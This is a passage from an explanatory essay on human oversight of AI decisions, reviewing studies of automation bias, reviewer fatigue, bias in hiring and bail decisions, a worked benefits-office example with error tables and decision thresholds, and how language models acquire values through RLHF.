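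Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the advice. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and Green lists it among the promising ideas that need further evaluation. It did not help here, since in the last block the participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The first group's unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but many of these participants evidently abandoned correct answers after seeing the advice.

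Schlicker and colleagues tentatively explain this using the participants' ratings of confidence and trust. As the system got worse, participants lost confidence in their own judgment sooner than they lost trust in the system. They had heard that it was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement with it as evidence that they were wrong. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly, 18 said they had noticed changes in it.

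The failure in the experiment was more severe than most real ones. Reliability collapsed within 40 recordings, always in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong picture, so it is unclear which change had the greater effect. A doctor in a clinic could examine the patient, which should make mistakes easier to catch. But the doctor would also be busier, and a real fault might come and go.

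Other medical experiments had similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In a smaller experiment on errors of omission, ten British screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% with an AI that failed to mark those cancers. Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a working clinic would see, so they show that AI errors can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in practice.

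Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, those who received deliberately flawed advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received its ordinary advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the problem. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to defer to advice. A second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict could defer in the same way.

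### Approval fatigue

A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, but a reviewer's job goes on for months, which leaves time for approval fatigue to set in. Mitchell and colleagues also describe shortcuts people take when checking an AI system's work. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code which passes its tests is correct. Other users take fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. These shortcuts save effort and often give the right answer, which is partly why people keep using them. People also find it hard to switch mid-task from quick, habitual judgment to the slower kind that catches unusual errors.

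A better interface can speed up review without reducing errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies. Participants who read an agent's long record of its steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In a benefits office, a reviewer who is more confident but no more accurate might be harder to correct on appeal.

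Part of the difficulty is the work itself. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* follows eight university tutors who spent three months checking an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week, a light load compared with 500 benefit claims. They still found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, and they liked being able to share examples with each other. But they remained unsure whether they had any effect, which was reasonable because the project used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

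The study did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, and there is little research on long-term oversight in general. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of the literature is either conceptual or relies on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate reviewers who know their cases well, or overestimate reviewers who have already checked hundreds of files.

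### Does proper checking use up the time saved?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that giving reviewers more time, one remedy for hurried approval, defeats the purpose of many uses of general-purpose AI. They write about policing, where forces are considering using language models to draft reports, summarise intelligence and sort incoming cases.

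The paper begins with narrow AI, which does a single defined task. A face-matching program, for example, gives a score, and its developers can measure how often such scores are wrong. The officer who reviews the score does a different job from the program. Instead of repeating the calculation, the officer adds information the program lacks, such as that the suspect was abroad at the time, and then decides.

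A language model that summarises a case file does work the officer would otherwise do. To find an error in the summary, the officer must either already know what a correct summary would contain or work it out from the file. If the officer already knows, the model has added nothing. If the officer has to work it out, the model hasn't saved the work it was meant to save. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can save this work only to the extent that it relaxes oversight, and they call promising both in full "incoherent".

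This argument's weak point is its assumption that checking an answer takes as much work as finding it. Someone might need ten minutes to find a signature in a long file but only seconds to confirm that it is on page 40. The argument is stronger for omissions, because if a summary leaves out a witness who contradicts the others, nothing in it shows the officer that the witness is missing.

When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which the court should grant only if the papers meet certain legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check each debt case, and the files average about 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 of these cases in which the court had granted judgment, and found that people working without AI also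 missed errors. In 4% of the cases, the defects were serious enough that the creditor should have received no judgment, and in 10% the judgment should have been smaller.

The researchers worked with judges and court attorneys to build an assistant from language models. It checks a case against each requirement and supports its recommendation with quotations and tables highlighted in the original papers. In a controlled experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a long search through documents, where the assistant cut errors by up to 62%.

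Relins and Birks would class this assistant as general-purpose AI because they go by the underlying model rather than the product built on it. Yet it both saved time and improved accuracy. Unlike in a police summary, lawyers had written down in advance what counted as a correct answer, and the citations let users confirm it quickly. The law students had more time than court staff, and the figures compare them with unaided students rather than measuring how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. Still, the study shows that the trade-off is not inevitable for every task a language model performs.

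Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex, open-ended written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. As an explanation, Sánchez suggests that a physician can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation, and others are possible, such as poor prompting.

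### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software estimated the risk, sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on that estimate, and marked suspicious areas for them.

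The procedure with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard one. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure. According to Sánchez, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, but the trial did not examine deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

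This trial is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment with a few dozen people, but it compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and had no group in which the AI decided alone. It therefore shows that the AI improved the radiologists' work, but does not measure how often they corrected the AI. The pooled experiments also found that people with AI did better than people alone.

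The arrangement also differed from the benefits office in three ways that probably mattered. A radiologist read every mammogram, including those the software rated as low risk, so a cancer the software missed could still be found. The readers were specialists doing their usual task. The software also marked a place on the image, which they could inspect at once.

Some screening programmes go further and keep the AI's opinion from the radiologists until they have given theirs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. That study found three readers better than the conventional arrangement. The heart-sound experiment also asked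 for an independent view first, but the same person then saw the advice and could change their answer to match it, rather than discussing the disagreement with colleagues.

Using AI may weaken the reviewer over time, even when it improves results. Sánchez reports a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth from 40% to 55%. In a separate study in Poland, experienced doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies performed without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using it routinely. The study covered only the three months before and after that change and did not assign clinics at random, so a change in patients could explain some of the fall. If AI use did contribute, the doctors were becoming less able to notice what the machine missed.

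### The arithmetic of the benefits office

The office has to judge how much its reviewer helps. Before any review, its system wrongly flags 200 of 10,000 claims and misses 100 improper ones. If the reviewer overturns 20% of the false flags, 40 honest claimants are cleared, 160 remain wrongly flagged, and the 100 improper claims still go undetected.

| False flags overturned | Honest claimants cleared | Honest claimants still flagged | Improper claims never seen | Mistakes left |
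|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 20% | 40 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| 58%, as in the last heart-sound block | 116 | 84 | 100 | 184 |
| All | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

At 20%, the reviewer reads 500 files to correct 40 mistakes, and the office's accuracy rises from 97.0% to 97.4%. Because the reviewer sees only flagged claims, even a perfect one would leave a third of the mistakes uncorrected, and more training or time would not change that.

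The table assumes that the reviewer never clears an improper claim by mistake. If the reviewer wrongly clears 40 of the 300 correct flags, about 13%, the total number of mistakes returns to 300 and the review doesn't improve accuracy. It only changes who bears the mistakes, since 40 honest people keep their payments and 40 improper claims go through. An office might reasonably prefer that outcome, but for reasons other than accuracy.

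Sending reviewers some of the unflagged cases lets them catch errors the AI missed, which better review of flagged cases cannot do. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for food benefits in the United States. It compares a method in which staff review only the cases the AI flags with one in which they also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. Assuming that staff fixed only 60% of the real errors the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with the first method and 24 with the second. The second method still depended heavily on the reviewer, because an ordinary review might later find an error the AI had missed, but nobody rechecked a flagged case that the reviewer had mishandled.

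The office would also have to find out what share of false flags its reviewer catches, which it cannot work out from approval figures. A reviewer who overturns 40 of 500 flags approves 92% of them, but so would a perfect reviewer if 92% of the flags were correct. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose giving people AI advice that contains known mistakes to see whether they notice. The office could do this with closed files, so that no claimant lost money. It would need many files, because a reviewer who catches 20% of false flags on average would catch anywhere from one to seven in most drills with 20 planted files, and about 12 to 28 in most drills with 100.

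## Which humans are in the loop, and which are left out?

How many false flags a reviewer catches depends partly on who the reviewer is, but "the human in the loop" can also mean people other than reviewers. Technology executives often promise that there will always be humans in the loop, but as Axios points out in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, it is unclear who they are. They could be the people who type requests into a chatbot, or users who take over at set moments. In one demonstration, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, handed control back to its user for passwords and payment details. They could also be employees who check finished work, or the people who label training data and score a model's answers.

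### Six people the phrase could mean

In the benefits office, the phrase could refer to at least six people or groups.

| Person | What they can see | What they can change | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | Old claims to mark as proper or improper | What the system learns, but no current claim | Little, since no claimant can trace a mistake to them |
| End user, such as a caseworker who looks up a score | The score and the claim on the screen | How they handle that claim | Wasted time or a complaint |
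| Reviewer | The 500 flagged files | Whether each of those payments stops | Blame for clearing a claim that proves improper |
| Manager | Totals, costs and complaints | Who reviews, how long they get, and whether the office keeps the system | The budget, a lawsuit or bad publicity |
| Decision subject | A letter with the outcome and perhaps a reason | Their own claim, if they appeal in time | The money they live on |
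| Affected community | Similar letters reaching many people they know | Nothing directly, though they can complain and campaign | The same mistake repeated, and neighbours who stop applying |

The claimants and their communities have the most to lose and the least power to change anything. In policies, the "human in the loop" is usually the reviewer. In medicine, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs (BMJ Future Health, 2026).

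What reviewers stand to lose can also affect their decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who treats an algorithm's recommendation as the default and so has something to lose by departing from it. A judge may hesitate to overrule a high-risk score, and a doctor may fear the consequences of ignoring a recommended procedure. Albright, an economist, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to judges by reducing their liability. If so, a reviewer can follow a recommendation without thinking it is correct, and training in automation bias would not help much. In the benefits office, a reviewer may have to explain clearing a fraudulent claim but can point to the flag after stopping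 an honest one.

Managers can reduce this pressure or make it worse. In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, which Duke Health summarises, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen list four things a clinician needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. Clinicians might acquire some of the knowledge themselves, but they cannot give themselves time or authority. *The EU AI Act*, a guide to compliance for healthcare facilities, tells each facility to designate qualified overseers and make sure they can adapt or deactivate the system. A reviewer's ability to do the job therefore depends heavily on managers, whom few people think of when they hear "human in the loop".

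### The neutral reviewer

In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint article in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that human-in-the-loop oversight in health care is more symbolic reassurance than real protection. They give three connected reasons. First, AI can amplify existing inequalities on an unprecedented scale. Second, oversight models assume a single, neutral reviewer, who misses "intersectional" harms, or harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Third, clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning the system's output.

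The objection to neutrality draws on feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how people's social position affects what they notice and know. Suppose the benefits system treats gaps in a person's address history as suspicious, and that this catches out women who moved to the country and lived with relatives before they had a lease. The 200 wrongly flagged claimants might then break down like this:

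| Honest claimants | Number | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women born abroad | 600 | 50 | 8.3% |
| Men born abroad | 600 | 10 | 1.7% |
| Women born in the country | 4,200 | 70 | 1.7% |
| Men born in the country | 4,200 | 70 | 1.7% |

If the office compared all women with all men, it would find rates of 2.5% and 1.7%, which might not worry anyone. If it compared people by birthplace, it would find 5.0% for those born abroad and 1.7% for those born in the country. It would have to compare by sex and birthplace together to see that women born abroad face five times the rate of everyone else.

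The reviewer cannot make that comparison, because the 50 files arrive scattered among 500 and the reviewer never sees the 550 honest women born abroad whom the system did not flag. Part of the failure therefore comes from where in the process the office has placed the reviewer, and a reviewer from any background would have the same problem. Background could still matter within a single file, since someone who had once lived with relatives after moving countries might recognise the gap as innocent. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue from social theory, and measuring how much a reviewer's background matters would take an experiment in which reviewers from different backgrounds read the same files.

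They also object to how current governance assigns responsibility, drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. On this view, blaming the doctor who approved a bad output hides the part the hospital and the developer played. Their remedies include moving liability onto those organisations and giving community-owned bodies the authority to suspend harmful systems. W. Nicholson Price II, one of the three law professors who listed the nine roles for a person in the loop, similarly thinks that oversight of medical AI relies too much on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

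Workload problems are worst in poorer countries. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that many clinicians there have extraordinarily large numbers of patients, little time and few diagnostic resources. They write that oversight that requires a person to be continuously available is "structurally unrealistic" in those settings and may even increase risk. For example, a patient could be left waiting for an approval that nobody has time to give.

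Participants in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, an interview study of people who work on AI in these countries, considered human review essential, partly because developers often train medical models on data from richer countries. They said that without local experts, the predictions may be biased or clinically irrelevant. One participant described a model with 99% accuracy that was of little practical use. These views are compatible with the *Lancet* argument, and together they imply that the clinics most likely to receive a badly fitting model are often the ones with the least time to check it.

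### The person being judged

Abulibdeh and colleagues want to relieve the reviewer of blame. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, thinks that research on oversight pays too much attention to the reviewer. Researchers ask how a judge, physician, caseworker or recruiter can keep exercising sound judgment while using AI, and Ji accepts that they have identified a real failure. But when a decision has serious consequences, Ji says, another central question is whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

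The heart-sound experiment fits this description. It measured what doctors and students did with recordings, and no patient was there to say the diagnosis seemed wrong.

Ji considers research on "recourse" as a possible exception. This research starts from the person who received an unfavourable decision and asks what they could change to get a different one. The benefits office might tell a claimant that the system would not have flagged their claim if they had included three more bank statements. This is useful, but Ji objects that recourse usually begins after someone else has set the target. The claimant learns how to satisfy the system but gets no say in whether bank statements are a sensible test of honesty.

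This criticism is part of a broader argument about life choices. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for big decisions that transform a person and are hard to undo. Ji argues that AI can weaken people's ability to make such decisions while they still appear to be choosing, and that disadvantaged people are the most exposed. Someone without well-informed relatives and teachers to offer other opinions may have only an AI system's career advice to go on, and less money or time to recover if that advice is bad.

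Much of the broader argument does not apply to the benefits office, because a claimant whose payment stops is not choosing a path in life. The criticism of oversight research still applies, because it requires only that the claimant knows something relevant that the reviewer doesn't, which is often true. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, an interview study, participants discussed software that would warn of a relapse. Many wanted human oversight, and not only from clinicians. They suggested that the person with psychosis, or a trusted friend or relative, should be able to report that an alert didn't match how the person actually was. One participant would try such a system only if it took their own view into account. Another sensibly added that the person would have to be in the right frame of mind.

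Under the United Kingdom's rules, adding a professional reviewer can give the person being judged less say in the decision. Once a reviewer is meaningfully involved, claimants lose the safeguards of Article 22C, including the chance to make representations, though they may still have an ordinary right of appeal.

Ji's argument works better as a case for giving claimants more power than for giving reviewers less responsibility. Reviewers should still do the checking because they can catch a mistake before the money stops, whereas claimants may be ill, busy or unaware that anything has happened. Michigan's MiDAS system, for example, relied on people to answer questionnaires that many of them were unlikely to see.

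### Do reviewers' own prejudices shape the outcome?

If no reviewer is neutral, reviewers might make a fair system unfair or fail to correct an unfair one. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested both possibilities in an experiment on hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

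They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play applicants. To stand in for performance at work, the applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To stand in for repaying a loan, they received credit worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to give back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI for each task. A "generic" AI predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

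Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between two applicants twelve times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Before choosing, the professionals stated what sort of applicant they preferred. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

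The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, despite the warning. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice.

This weak influence still changed who lost out. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. With the fair AI, that difference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. But the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality. German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italian professionals Italian ones, and personal preferences affected choices about as much with AI as without it. The results therefore reflected both the professionals' biases and the AI's.

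Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. These participants saw themselves as representing their employer, did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that organisations should move from relying on individual overseers to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases and continuously monitors outcomes.

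The stakes were small, and each applicant was described only by a short list of characteristics, whereas a real recruiter would consider much more. The result also differs from that of another large experiment, in which the reviewers' own prejudices seemed to matter much less than the AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five job candidates. Two candidates were White, two were from one other racial group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

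With no AI, or with one that recommended both groups equally, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only one group, whether White or non-White, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time. In exploratory analyses, neither participants' stated beliefs about race nor their scores on an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, helped to explain their choices. The recommendations often swayed even people who considered them poor.

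Differences in study design may explain why these participants followed the AI so much more closely than the European professionals did. The candidates were equally good, so the AI's recommendation could decide between them, and participants had only four minutes. Nobody had warned them that the AI might discriminate. Most were not hiring specialists, although those with more hiring experience did no better. A biased system may steer reviewers especially easily when they are hurried and have no strong reason to prefer one candidate, even if they would have been fair alone.

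Records from an actual recruitment agency are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters can review 100 AI-recommended candidates before searching the database themselves, or skip the recommendations. Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, so 1 means parity and anything lower means women were selected less often.

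| Who made the selection | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone, taking its top candidates | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations, overall | 0.85 |
| – candidates they contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they then found themselves | 0.88 |

Recruiters made the AI's list fairer, and the fairest selections came from the searches they ran after looking at the list. But recruiters chose which vacancies to use the AI for, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so differences between the vacancies could explain some of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85. Women also remained under-represented among the people contacted in 74 of 87 job categories, including nursing and childcare.

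Two features of the agency's process could help explain the better result. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, which gives them less information that could prompt prejudice. Recruiters who dislike the AI's list can also look for other people, whereas participants in the two experiments could only choose from the applicants they were shown. The reviewer in the benefits office is in a similar position to those participants.

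### Would different reviewers help?

Abulibdeh and colleagues think current oversight expects too much of reviewers, but Hardoon, a former chief data officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, worries that regulators ask reviewers to prove too little. He says organisations demand complete transcripts and an emergency off switch for an AI agent in a call centre, but judge the people handling the same calls by occasional samples and a supervisor's opinion. He attributes this partly to habit, because law and professional norms have governed human decisions for centuries, and partly to the comfort of having a named person to blame.

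Hardoon would subject the people in the loop to bias audits, limits on their authority and real-time monitoring for fatigue, much as some cars monitor drivers for drowsiness. He admits that some workers would find this invasive and dehumanising, that unions would resist and that labour costs could rise. If reviewers are making mistakes because they have only two minutes per file, monitoring will record their tiredness but won't give them more time, so Hardoon's standards would also have to cover the manager who set the pace.

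His demand for evidence is nevertheless reasonable, and Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) provide some in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges saw an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and could override its recommendation. Judges received cases more or less at random, so their records could be compared. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's record with an estimate of what the algorithm alone would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants.

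Overall, the judges' overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, while the rest did better than it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, though a judge who pursued another aim, such as mercy, could look inaccurate by this measure. The estimates also depend on inferring how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

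The better judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. Their demographics, politics and years of experience resembled the other judges', although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about a different defendant's arrest for a violent crime.

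These findings count against the simplest remedy, replacing one reviewer with another from a different group. The European experiment supports the same conclusion, because replacing a German recruiter with an Italian one would probably change which nationality benefits. Neither study tested the *Lancet* claim directly, though, and a reviewer with average overall accuracy can still be unusually good at noticing one kind of harm.

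An organisation could instead choose reviewers by their results. The benefits office could give every candidate the same closed files with planted mistakes and appoint those who did best. That would answer Hardoon better than appointing by job title, but good reviewers may be scarce. If only the best tenth of the bail judges heard cases, each would hear ten times as many. A court could let every judge hear cases and restrict overrides to the best, but then most defendants would have no effective human in the loop.

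Another option is to give the job to a group. *The doctor's blind spot*, a newsletter essay, describes a study in which a mixed panel examined medical algorithms. An engineer might notice a fault in the data, a social scientist might see that a variable stood in for race or poverty, and a clinician might spot reasoning that made no medical sense. The study also recommended including patient advocates and community members. Researchers can gather such knowledge from people outside a panel too. WIDE+'s *Online Roundtable Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025) reports on FINDHR, a project that collected accounts of intersectional discrimination from 167 people at increased risk of it in seven European countries.

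A panel could not read 500 files a week, so it would have to look for patterns and leave individual cases to a reviewer. In the benefits office, it might well ask why so many women born abroad appear among the false flags. To learn that these women are falsely flagged at five times everyone else's rate, it would also need records of the claims the system did not flag, which only the office can provide.

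## Whose values does the system apply, and can a reviewer change them?

In the benefits office, women born abroad face more false flags because somebody let the system treat gaps in an address history as suspicious. Somebody made that choice before any file reached the reviewer. When developers build a system that scores people, they also decide what it should predict, which recorded fact will stand in for that, whose past decisions it will learn from, and how high a score must be to trigger action. Each choice favors some people over others, so the system applies somebody's values even if nobody wrote them down.

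### Targets, proxies and labels

Ji describes the first step as translating need into a predicted cost and merit into a score. A hospital that wants to give extra care to the patients who need it most has no record of "need", so it may predict each patient's future bills instead. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which examines predictions by language models, notes that cost is an imperfect proxy for need. A patient who can't get to a doctor costs very little, even if they are very ill.

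Child welfare agencies have a similar problem, because they cannot directly observe harm to a child. The same paper uses a proxy, whether somebody refers the family to the agency again within six months. But a referral also depends on who is watching the family, and an investigation may itself change what happens next. Developers therefore have to decide which risk they mean. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes several targets, where Y is the outcome and X is what the agency knows about the family:

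- E[Y | X], the average outcome in similar past cases, whatever the agency did about them;
- E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome if the agency does nothing;
- E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the difference that stepping in would make.

The families at greatest risk are not always the ones who would benefit most from help. Ranking families by the second target gives priority to those in most danger, while ranking them by the third gives priority to those the agency can help most. People disagree about which is fairer, and more data would not settle the disagreement.

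The benefits office has made similar choices. Its label "improper" may cover both a mistake on a form and deliberate fraud. If the labels come from old investigations, the system learns what past investigators looked for. The office also chose to search for overpayments, when it could have built a system to find people who receive less than they are owed. The reviewer can decide that a flagged claim is proper, but cannot make the system search for underpayments.

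In *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”*, Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) want developers to answer three questions in writing before they train a model: who benefits from what it optimises, who bears disproportionate risk, and how else they could define success. The researchers argue that the answers shape the labels and performance measures, which are hard to change later. They are still testing their approach.

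### The threshold

Somebody has to decide how high a score must be for the office to act. Let p be the probability that a claim is improper, C_fp the cost of stopping a proper payment (a false positive), and C_fn the cost of missing an improper one (a false negative).

If the office stops the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it pays, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Stopping is worthwhile when it has the lower expected cost:

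(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

Adding p × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < p × (C_fp + C_fn), and therefore

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces this rule to medical papers that Pauker and Kassirer published from 1975, and mentions fraud detection among its uses. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly stopping a payment is nine times worse than missing an overpayment, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9.

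To see what the difference means for claimants, suppose the office's 500 flagged claims fall into two groups. In one group of 50, each claim is 96% likely to be improper. In the other 450, each is 56% likely. With no reviewer, the two thresholds would have these results:

| Threshold | Payments stopped | Honest claimants stopped | Improper claims paid | Total cost if the mistakes are equally bad | Total cost if a wrongful stop is nine times worse |
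|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 1,900 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 2 | 352 | 354 | 370 |

Each threshold is better under its own assumption about how bad each kind of error is. An economist could estimate how much money the office loses on an improper claim, but how bad it is for an honest family to go a month without income is partly a moral question.

A reviewer who thinks a wrongful stop is nine times worse than a missed fraud could try to apply the 0.9 threshold by clearing all 450 of the less certain claims. The reviewer would need to see the scores and overturn 90% of the flags, which a manager might well take as a refusal to do the job. A reviewer who worried more about missed fraud could do nothing, because claims below the system's threshold never reach reviewers. Reviewers can clear individual flagged claims, but doing so doesn't change the threshold for later cases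 or other reviewers.

The right threshold also depends on what the reviewer does. If a flag only sends the file to a reviewer, a false one mainly takes up the reviewer's time, so the office can justify a much lower threshold than if the system suspends payments automatically. But if the office sets a low threshold because a person will check, and that person then approves nearly every suspension, the office ends up stopping payments on evidence it considered good enough only for a second look.

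Dominitz and Manski note that the costs vary from person to person. A wrongful stop, for example, does more harm to a claimant with no savings than to one with some. The best threshold therefore varies too, yet organisations commonly apply the same one to everyone. They also note that the formula assumes the probabilities are right. If the model is flawed, a different threshold may work better than the one the formula gives. An office that buys its scores from a provider therefore can't safely choose a threshold from its own values alone, and must also check how accurate the scores are.

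### How language models acquire values

The office might also use a language model to summarise files or write to claimants. Such a model's values come largely from people's ratings of its answers and from principles its developer writes, and they are not stored in any single number.

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model that gives each answer a reward, r. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual assumption, which is that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

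1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two-thirds of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's reward is about 0.69 higher. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, without letting it drift too far from the original model. The formula has no term for who the rater is, so the third who preferred B only make the gap smaller, whether they were careless or hold a different religion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

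Written principles make some of these values visible. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's published Model Spec as an evolving document of background values and explicit rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four possible answers to contentious requests. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

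This is substantial agreement, but all the participants could read English, and the AI model that applied the principles had itself learned from human preferences. OpenAI also decided how to handle the disagreements, adopting some changes, deferring others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

### How much raters disagree

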